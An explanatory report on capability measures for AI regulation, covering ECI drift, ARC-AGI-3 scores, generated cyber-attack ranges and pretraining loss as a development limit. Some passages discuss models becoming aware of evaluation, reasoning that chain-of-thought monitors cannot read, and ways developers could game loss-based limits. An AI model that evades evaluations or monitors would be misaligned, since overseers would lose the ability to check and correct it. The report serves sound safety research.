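If a regulator had set a limit of 165 ECI points in autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 would have been below it in Lee's comparison, at 164, and above it on October 23, at 166. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new results for some models can change the scores of others whose own results have stayed the same.

GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169, though several things may have contributed. Epoch AI may have obtained more results for the model, and it changed its statistical method in November. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the new method as a way to estimate uncertainty better. Bogaart and colleagues report that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Epoch AI also changes the set of benchmarks, with seven additions announced in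 July alone (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026), and it may revise the two fixed points at 130 and 150.

These shifts of two or three points equal only about two months of progress at the current rate, whereas the top score on the Artificial Analysis index once fell by 23 points in a single revision. A limit of 165 would probably continue to separate roughly the same models, but it would be unreliable for any model within a few points of it.

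A regulator could prevent the drift by freezing the scale, keeping the difficulties and slopes from the day the rule was written and calculating only the capability of each new model. But at 14 points a year, the leading models would gain 28 points in two years, more than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. They would then have near-perfect scores on many of the frozen benchmarks. Someone would have to add harder benchmarks and link them to the old scale using models tested on both, and every link adds some error.

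The uncertainty in each score is a bigger problem than the drift. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to about half a year of progress. If the limit were 155, the model would pass on its best estimate, even though its true score might well be above the limit. A screen could use the upper end of the interval instead, but this would produce more false alarms.

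The new statistical method allows a more direct rule, because it gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A developer could require full testing of any new model with more than, say, a 5% chance of being more capable than the strongest model that has already passed. This rule would not need a fixed number of points, so changes to the scale would matter less.

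Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. The near-tie between the S-curve and the straight line supports this argument, since the data don't settle which shape is right and the two shapes put different distances between models. A cut-off can still work without equal steps, because it only requires the models to be in the correct order. The objection is more serious for a rule such as "repeat the dangerous-capability evaluations after every gain of 5 points", which assumes that each 5-point step adds a similar amount of risk.

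It also affects attempts to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, which may be the most useful thing an index can do for safety. Anthropic already tracks its models' progress with an index of this kind, as the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe. In simulations by Ho and colleagues where all models began improving twice as fast, their method usually detected the change within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no change, which is too often for a deployment threshold but could be acceptable for a screen. In the real data, progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of the factor of 2 that would have set off the alarm.

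An acceleration in the index may be limited to a few subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have trained their models hardest. If developers turn to other subjects, a model that reaches 165 in 2028 could have different abilities from one that reached it in 2026. The regulator would have to keep running dangerous-capability evaluations on models near the limit to find out whether a score of 165 still meant the same level of danger.

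## Task suites generated by program

Models eventually outgrow or memorise most of the benchmarks that feed a capability index, and researchers then have to write harder ones. Procedural generation creates new test tasks without anyone writing each one by hand. A designer writes a program, the generator, that turns a random number, the seed, into a task and a way of checking the answer. The same seed always produces the same task, so other researchers can repeat a test exactly, and a new seed produces a task that no model has seen. Legg and Veness's AIQ also creates its environments by program, but it draws code at random, which rarely produces anything a person would recognise as a task. Most designers of generators instead start with a particular game or puzzle in mind.

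### Training levels and test levels

A researcher with a generator can train an agent on tasks from some seeds and test it on tasks from others. The difference between the two results is the generalisation gap:

gap = average score on training tasks − average score on unseen tasks.

A large gap between an agent's scores on its training tasks and on new tasks suggests that it memorised the training tasks. A small gap is a good sign only if both scores are high, because an agent that fails every task also has no gap.

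The best-known early example is Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games from OpenAI. In each game, a program chooses each level's layout and images, and where and when objects appear. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. With small training sets, agents did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on in almost every game. Some games needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

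In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues always gave the agents the same levels in the same order, roughly as an ordinary Atari game would. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Their training scores alone would have badly overstated their ability.

Procgen also produces a single number, by rescaling each game's result R to (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min) and taking the plain average over the 16 games. R_min and R_max roughly mark the worst and best possible results. Testing on more levels makes the number more precise. With 10,000 unseen levels and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is half a percentage point. But this precision applies only to those 16 games. An agent that can handle every possible level of a maze game has learned that game, but its score is no evidence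 of how it would do on a seventeenth game.

DeepMind tried to widen the range with XLand, a simulated 3D playground described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Its generator varies the terrain, objects, other players and goal. A goal combines simple conditions with "and" and "or", such as standing near a purple cube or holding a yellow sphere while an opponent cannot see it. Agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. They then earned some reward in all but a handful of the unseen generated tasks, and those few were impossible even for people. DeepMind also compared agents by percentiles of their results across tasks, so that excellent scores on some games could not hide total failure on others.

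A 2023 sequel, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. It measured how quickly the agent improved over several attempts at the same new task. Every XLand task still shares the same physics and kinds of objects, so even this huge space contains nothing like a computer network.

### Redrawn questions and new games

Testing a language model is harder because outsiders don't know which tasks were in its training data. They can't directly compare its scores on tasks it has seen with its scores on new ones, but they can generate new details for a published question and see whether the score falls.

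GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024, generates new versions of problems from a well-known grade-school mathematics set. They turned 100 problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and drew 50 versions of each. Many models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding a sentence that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the kiwis were small, lowered scores far more.

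Redrawing the values in the questions barely affected the strongest models on its own, even in 2024, and grade-school problems are now far too easy for the leading models. A drop in score does not always prove memorisation, since new numbers can make the arithmetic harder. The lasting weakness is that 5,000 questions generated from 100 templates are variations on only 100 underlying problems.

Reasoning Gym (Stojanovski and colleagues, 2025) has more than 100 task generators, covering subjects such as algebra, logic, graph problems and simple games. Each one has a program that checks answers and settings that make the tasks harder, for example by enlarging a graph. A tester can therefore raise the difficulty when models improve, which a fixed benchmark doesn't allow. The suite is mainly for training models, though, and a developer can train on the same generators that someone else uses for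 testing.

Games offer more variety. Ying and colleagues argued in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) that tests should keep introducing games whose underlying rules are new. In their *AI GameStore* (2026), language models write simplified versions of popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, and people check and refine the results. On most of the first 100 games, the best of seven models scored less than 10% of the human average. The models date from around the start of 2026, so this result is probably out of date. The method should stay useful for longer, because people keep inventing games that the generator can draw on.

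### Why Chollet wants to measure learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave the main theoretical argument for testing AI on unfamiliar tasks. He argues that a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It beat professionals, but within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

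Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, his measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is what it has learned since. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't reveal. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, both with priors of 0.2, but one needed experience of 0.1 and the other 0.7. The first gets three times the credit, because its priors and experience add up to 0.3 and the second's add up to 0.9. Chollet defines all three quantities through Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. The measure is also still a weighted average over tasks that someone has to choose.

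The argument is convincing about intelligence but less helpful for a release decision. A model that had practised on millions of simulated break-ins would score low on Chollet's formula and could still empty a bank account. Learning efficiency matters more for dangerous abilities that no one has trained or tested, because a model that learns quickly might acquire them after release.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

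Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet made the tasks by hand. They require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

AI systems took about five years to score well on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved roughly 20% of the hidden tasks, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Scores then rose sharply with reasoning models, and a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024 using a very large amount of computing. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in one task. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 on the first version. The best score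 among commercial models was 37.6% in December 2025, ARC Prize reported. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, a year later, four competition teams passed 85% with offline systems, and the winner scored 91.25%.

People wrote the official test tasks in both versions, but programs have generated huge numbers of similar tasks for training. Michael Hodel wrote a generator for each of the 400 public training tasks in ARC-AGI-1, and the winners of the 2025 competition also trained on synthetic tasks. The foundation believes leading models have seen large amounts of ARC-like data, whether or not their developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the grids, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. Chollet warned about gaining skill through this kind of training, which could cover so much of the space of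 possible tasks that a "new" one would no longer require much adaptation.

Faisal also mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is close to the best commercial score of a year earlier, although the two test sets may not be identical. The model is smaller than the smallest version of GPT-2 and could hardly help anyone carry out a cyberattack or make a virus.

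### The games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and chooses actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out from the results.

People design these games too. The foundation set up its own studio, which produced 25 public games and 110 private ones. Programs only check the games, for example to make sure that random play solves a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

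The studio also tests games for novelty. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as their separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions take 1,000 lines each, a joint solution of 900 lines would count against the pair. Two levels from one Procgen game would almost certainly fail this test, because a single good program plays both. This similarity between levels is the basic limit of procedural generation, and it explains why the studio found ideas harder to produce than code.

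A model scores higher on a level when it finishes in fewer actions. If people typically need h actions and the model takes a, it scores about (h/a)² for that level. With h = 10, a model that needs 20 actions gets 25% and one that needs 50 gets 4%. The tester stops the attempt at 50 actions. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over games.

A score of 100% does not represent average human performance. The foundation says humans can solve all the games, but it required that at least two of ten testers finish each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

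Counting actions is a practical substitute for Chollet's measure of experience, but it covers only experience gained during the test. A developer could still lower a system's action count by training it on similar games beforehand. The official leaderboard excludes systems prepared specially for the benchmark, but the foundation can't inspect a commercial model's training data.

### From under 1% to 100%

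When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that both newer models still scored below 0.5%. Scores rose very quickly after that.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
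| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The 81.2% comes from Faisal's account of the results ARC Prize released on December 4.

The two setups differ mainly in what they keep from earlier moves. The standard setup discards the model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it writes down, so the model has to work out much of the game again. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and condenses the history when it grows too long, as OpenAI's own products do. OpenAI had already tried these two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth as many output tokens.

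Memory can affect scores more than reasoning does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the adapted setup scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", while the standard setup scored 62.7% at maximum effort. At maximum effort, a full run cost about $17,000 with the adapted setup and $26,000 with the standard one.

The harness, or surrounding software, explains only part of the difference, though The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the difference to it. GPT-6 Astra's adapter contains no strategies for the games, and the plans it preserves are the model's own. It differs greatly from the specialised setups that researchers built around a few public games in early 2026, in which people had supplied much of the solution. One such setup took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game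 the model scored 0% with or without it. GPT-6 Astra's adapter helped across nearly the whole private set, which is hard to explain unless the model could already learn the games.

The Decoder reported in July that ARC Prize defended the standard setup as fair because every model gets the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The standard score is reasonable for comparing companies, but the higher score is a better guide for safety decisions because an attacker will use whatever setup works best. A rule that restricted models scoring above 60% on the standard setup would not have restricted Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% there but solves almost everything when it can keep its reasoning.

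Even the developer's setup may not show the most a model can do. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses an open model and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and save what they learn in files. Much of the result comes from Frieder's engineering, and the competition's games are not the ones used to test commercial models. Still, anyone who can download an open model can add such engineering after its release, when it is too late for a deployment threshold to prevent this.

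### What the jump does to a threshold

Suppose a regulator had decided in March 2026 to require extra safeguards for any model scoring above 10% on ARC-AGI-3. That threshold would have looked cautious at the time, at twenty times the best score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and would have stayed below it. GPT-6 Astra, announced at the start of September, far exceeded it, and no model with a score in between had given the regulator time to prepare. If the regulator had used OpenAI's two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol might well have triggered the rule, although its score with them, 38.3%, was on the easier public games.

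The scoring rule makes the change in ability look more abrupt than it was. A model that finished every level with four times as many actions as people would score about 6%, under the limit, even though it could solve every game. If it then cut its actions to the human level, it would score 100%. The rule can't explain the whole rise, because the models of early 2026 could barely play. ARC Prize adds that frontier models behave in an almost binary way. Once a model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so its score can rise steeply.

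At 100%, the benchmark cannot show that a later model is more capable. ARC-AGI-1 was useful for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months before a model nearly completed it. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027. It says the series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and it selects tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models. This is a good way to discover what models still lack, but it guarantees that the scale will keep changing, whereas a fixed threshold needs a constant scale.

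Even so, a rise from under 1% to over 60% in less than six months is a good reason to rerun every dangerous-capability evaluation. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in capability, but notes that its games have fixed, closed-ended rules and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Generating networks to attack

A generator could instead produce tasks that resemble the dangerous activity. Hacking suits this method because a program can check whether an attack succeeded, for instance by hiding a secret on the target machine and seeing whether the attacker retrieves it. Security teachers have used similar generators for years. SecGen, which Schreuders and colleagues released in 2017, creates virtual machines with randomly chosen weaknesses for students to find.

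The hard part is generating a whole network, or cyber range, in which one break-in leads to the next. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with 257 small environments, each containing one publicly known software flaw. AI agents attacked them and recorded what each successful attack required and what it gave the attacker. A program then looked for sequences of three flaws in which each attack provided what the next one required. Being able to read a file, for example, is no use if the next step requires running commands. The program checked 23,789 proposed sequences and kept 1,840. An agent with instructions for each exploit then attempted the full attack on each of these and succeeded in 1,148.

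In a sample of 200 candidates, 190 networks started up properly, but the agent completed the attack in only 120. Without that last check, the other 70 would have looked like working tests, and a model's failure on them would have counted as evidence of safety even if no solution existed.

When Jiang and colleagues named the flaws but gave no instructions for exploiting them, Kimi-K3 completed 55.7% of the attacks and GPT-5.6-Luna 23.5%. When they gave only an entry address and an objective, the models completed 15.4% and 4.5%. Even with the flaws named, between a quarter and almost half of the runs that got past the first machine failed later in the chain, depending on the model. A set of isolated hacking puzzles would not measure the difficulty of completing a chain. These scores are not upper limits on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt of at most an hour and refusals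 counted as failures.

The suite's 1,148 tasks also cover only 287 different attack sequences, each in four sizes of network. Every sequence follows a straight line through three machines with publicly known flaws, so a model that had discovered a new flaw in widely used software would get no credit for it unless the flaw opened one of those machines. The suite leaves out attacks that the checking agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could not complete even with instructions. When Kimi-K3 retried 150 rejected networks, it solved 12. As with C-test ONE, a modest model certified the tasks, but here that model's skill at carrying out attacks limits how hard the test can be.

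Other researchers are working on some of these gaps. In *ScenarioForge* (2026), a language model proposes an exercise and ordinary software decides which available components can build it. Without that software, a frontier model produced at most 41 working builds out of 50. The prototype in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds AI defenders that change the network during the attack, whereas a conventional range changes only in response to the attacker. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), it is an open problem to show that generated ranges reflect real, evolving threats and are not merely "structurally correct but substantively limited".

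A generator of realistic attacks can produce material for training agents to hack, a risk that a puzzle generator doesn't carry. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, automatically packaged 658 hacking challenges and trained agents on 486 successful runs. The agents improved by up to 9.9 percentage points on three hacking benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues collected 5,541 records of attacks that could help train future agents, and they restrict access to the complete records and exploit instructions.

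If a generated suite tests for a dangerous capability, its result has to be reported separately, because an average over a hundred generators would hide it.

Biology is much less suited to this approach. A program can generate any number of written questions about growing a virus and check the answers against a key, but it can't generate a contaminated cell culture or check whether a novice noticed the contamination. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from language models at that kind of work. Changing a program's seed produces new written questions with almost no effort, while each new laboratory task needs equipment, materials and days of someone's time.

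## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit on development

Pretraining loss is a general measure of how well a language model predicts text it has never seen. Developers already calculate it during training, and it requires no task designers, practice networks or laboratories. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that this call left open how to measure their speed. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that loss alone would not be enough.

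### Prediction as compression

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards outputs such as correct solutions and working code. Pretraining loss describes only the base model.

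To measure it, a tester takes text that the model did not train on and notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), summed over the N tokens of the text.

Suppose the text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. Their average, 1.39, is the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 4 here. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy loss".

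With base-2 logarithms, the four tokens take 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, or 8 bits in total. C-test ONE counts its hints in bits in the same way. A compression program can store the text in about 8 bits by using the model's probabilities to give likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones, and anyone with the same model can recover the text. Without a model, picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits, so the same text would need about 66 bits. A model that predicts the text better therefore compresses it further. Kolmogorov complexity is the ideal limit of compression, but it also counts the length of the model itself, which the loss leaves out.

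Predicting text well requires many abilities. A model that can multiply will predict "391" after "17 × 23 =", and one that can work out what a computer program does has a better chance of predicting its next line. A measure of prediction might therefore also measure general capability.

Pretraining loss is still an average in which predicting each token is a small task with equal weight, so the choice of text determines how much each ability counts. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on knowing about a particular software flaw. If a model's probability for the correct token in those cases rises from 1/1,000 to nearly 1, its loss on them falls by 6.9 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.0007. Loss also measures only prediction, which is all the base model does. Hutter's AIXI combines a predictor with a planner that chooses actions, and loss does not measure the planning.

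### Pachocki's case for common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI techniques are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large dataset. On this view, surprising new abilities appear mainly when compression improves, whether or not anyone was aiming for them. He acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of the company, but thinks the need for shared safety measures is more urgent.

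OpenAI measured its models on source code from inside the company. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures:

| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | – |
| About 0.76 | A later model | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| About 0.68–0.70 | Still to come | "Further transformative capabilities" |

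If the tokens are comparable, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the same code compresses into 23% less space. That sounds modest beside the difference between an early chatbot and a system that does original mathematics, so the scale is hard to interpret. In a comment included in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

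Pachocki does not claim to know what will appear at pretraining losses between 0.68 and 0.70. He writes that developers may not be testing for it today. This possibility is the best argument for using a general measure alongside specific tests. He also expects current methods of checking models to work less well as loss falls, and models to become more aware of when they are being trained or evaluated.

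He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and would then set another limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Such a limit would apply even to a model the developer never intended to release, unlike a deployment threshold.

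One advantage of using pretraining loss as a limit is that a lower loss arguably reflects better thinking of the kind a monitor can't read, because a base model can't write out its reasoning before each prediction when its loss is measured. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

Pretraining loss also has practical advantages as a limit. A developer knows the loss before RL begins, and can measure it on newly written text that no model could have memorised. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete. Better training methods also lower the loss, but a limit on computing power would miss them. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations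 in training, far less than outsiders had assumed. METR's Ajeya Cotra welcomed OpenAI's data and called perplexity a natural metric to build limits around.

### The acceleration of 2026

Two days after OpenAI published the data, METR analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fits two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, excluding an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

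At the faster rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the slower rate, the same progress would take roughly three to four years. The case for agreeing on a limit quickly is much stronger if the recent rate continues.

The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. OpenAI's series has only 13 models, which is few for estimating two slopes, a level and a breakpoint. The slow early rate is also an average of two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then changed little over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

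Some of the curve's shape may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase suggests the figures may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict, which could have hidden some progress in 2024. The tokenizer change would not by itself explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small. Ord also notes that newer models train with more emphasis on code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general progress.

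Another, more ordinary explanation for the acceleration is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company had failed for about two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Computing power that OpenAI had previously been unable to use well could also have contributed to the steep fall. gw calls the catch-up explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. If this explanation is right, the fall since February is a poor basis for predicting 2027, because a backlog of delayed improvements eventually runs out. Pachocki, however, thinks another "avalanche" of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

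Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling, so the change at OpenAI looks sharper. A company without OpenAI's two-year delay would show Anthropic's pattern, so the comparison gives gw's explanation some independent support. It doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration across the industry.

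### When loss and capability part ways

If loss measures general capability, other measures should have accelerated in early 2026 too. METR finds no matching acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or its own METR Capability Index.

The reverse happened in 2024, when ECI accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models but OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist breaks this acceleration down by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL for reasoning caused both changes, and that Anthropic adopted it later. If so, a measure taken before RL, such as pretraining loss, would not have shown either change.

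In a lightly reviewed note on December 5, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a hypothesis to explain the mismatch. Some models gain more than others from writing more output tokens, for example by reasoning longer. Capability indices allow flexible use of output tokens, while loss doesn't involve output tokens. OpenAI's score on an index could therefore rise steadily while the source of the gains shifted from longer reasoning to better prediction.

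If the hypothesis is correct, two models with the same index score could differ in how much they depend on long written reasoning, which a monitor can at least read. Pretraining loss could help tell them apart, even though it is a poor way to rank models by overall ability.

Some evidence also suggests that the index missed something in 2026. GPT-6 Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 and the new mathematical results both came after OpenAI's loss had begun to fall steeply. But RL and the surrounding software were improving at the same time, so the timing alone doesn't show that better prediction produced the gain or the results.

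### Kaplan's examples

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He published Anthropic's loss curve in return for OpenAI's. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, the most important being that it doesn't measure what RL adds.

His examples compare loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of ECI, as Faisal and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) report:

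| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal to 3.6 and 3.7 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal to 3.5 and 3.7 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal to 3.5 and 3.6 | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on the index. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 differ by 20 points on Epoch AI's public version of the index. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable.

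RL may not account for all of these gains. Epoch AI points out that heavier use of RL, written reasoning and more computing power for each answer all arrived within a few months of one another. It found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The gains may therefore depend partly on how much a model can reason and retry. Pretraining loss still fails as a limit, because it also misses gains from extra reasoning time.

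Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A low loss can therefore be a reason for concern. But a developer that wants to exempt a model from further testing needs an upper bound on what the model can do, which a high loss doesn't provide.

The table also partly supports Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. Lower loss may still mean greater ability when post-training is similar. GPT-4.5's base model might also have overtaken o3 if given the same RL, so its loss could indicate potential that OpenAI had not yet developed and that someone who stole the base model could try to develop.

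### How a developer could move the number

Kaplan also objects that choices in training and evaluation can change a model's loss without a comparable change in what it can do. Under a limit, a developer benefits from a higher loss, which is easier to produce than a lower one.

In an extreme example from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. A milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose a model gives every token containing a "z" a probability of one in a million, and these tokens make up 1% of the text. Its average loss rises by about 0.13. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then score 0.89, close to GPT-4's loss, though it had lost little besides the ability to spell some words.

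Developers could also make defensible choices that have a similar effect. If the limit uses a test on source code, a developer could leave some code out of pretraining and teach programming later through RL. The finished model might write code just as well, even though the base model would predict it less well.

Differences between tokenizers distort comparisons of loss per token, even when everyone acts in good faith. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one tokenizer divides the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the losses per token are 1.00 and 0.80. That difference is nearly as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model with groundbreaking results in mathematics,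 but it comes entirely from the tokenizers. Under a limit on loss per token, Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit than they should.

Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score. OpenAI employees quickly replied to Manheim that this adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. They are right that the adjustment is easy, but it fixes only the units. The companies also need to measure loss on the same text. Kaplan says that each lab currently uses its own data, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

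In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the capabilities it cares about. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy, but thinks most other plausible metrics are easier to game than a pretrained model's perplexity. An outside auditor could make sabotage harder by choosing new text after training and comparing losses across several subjects. A model that predicted law and chemistry well but was strangely bad at code would attract attention.

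### What a cap would change

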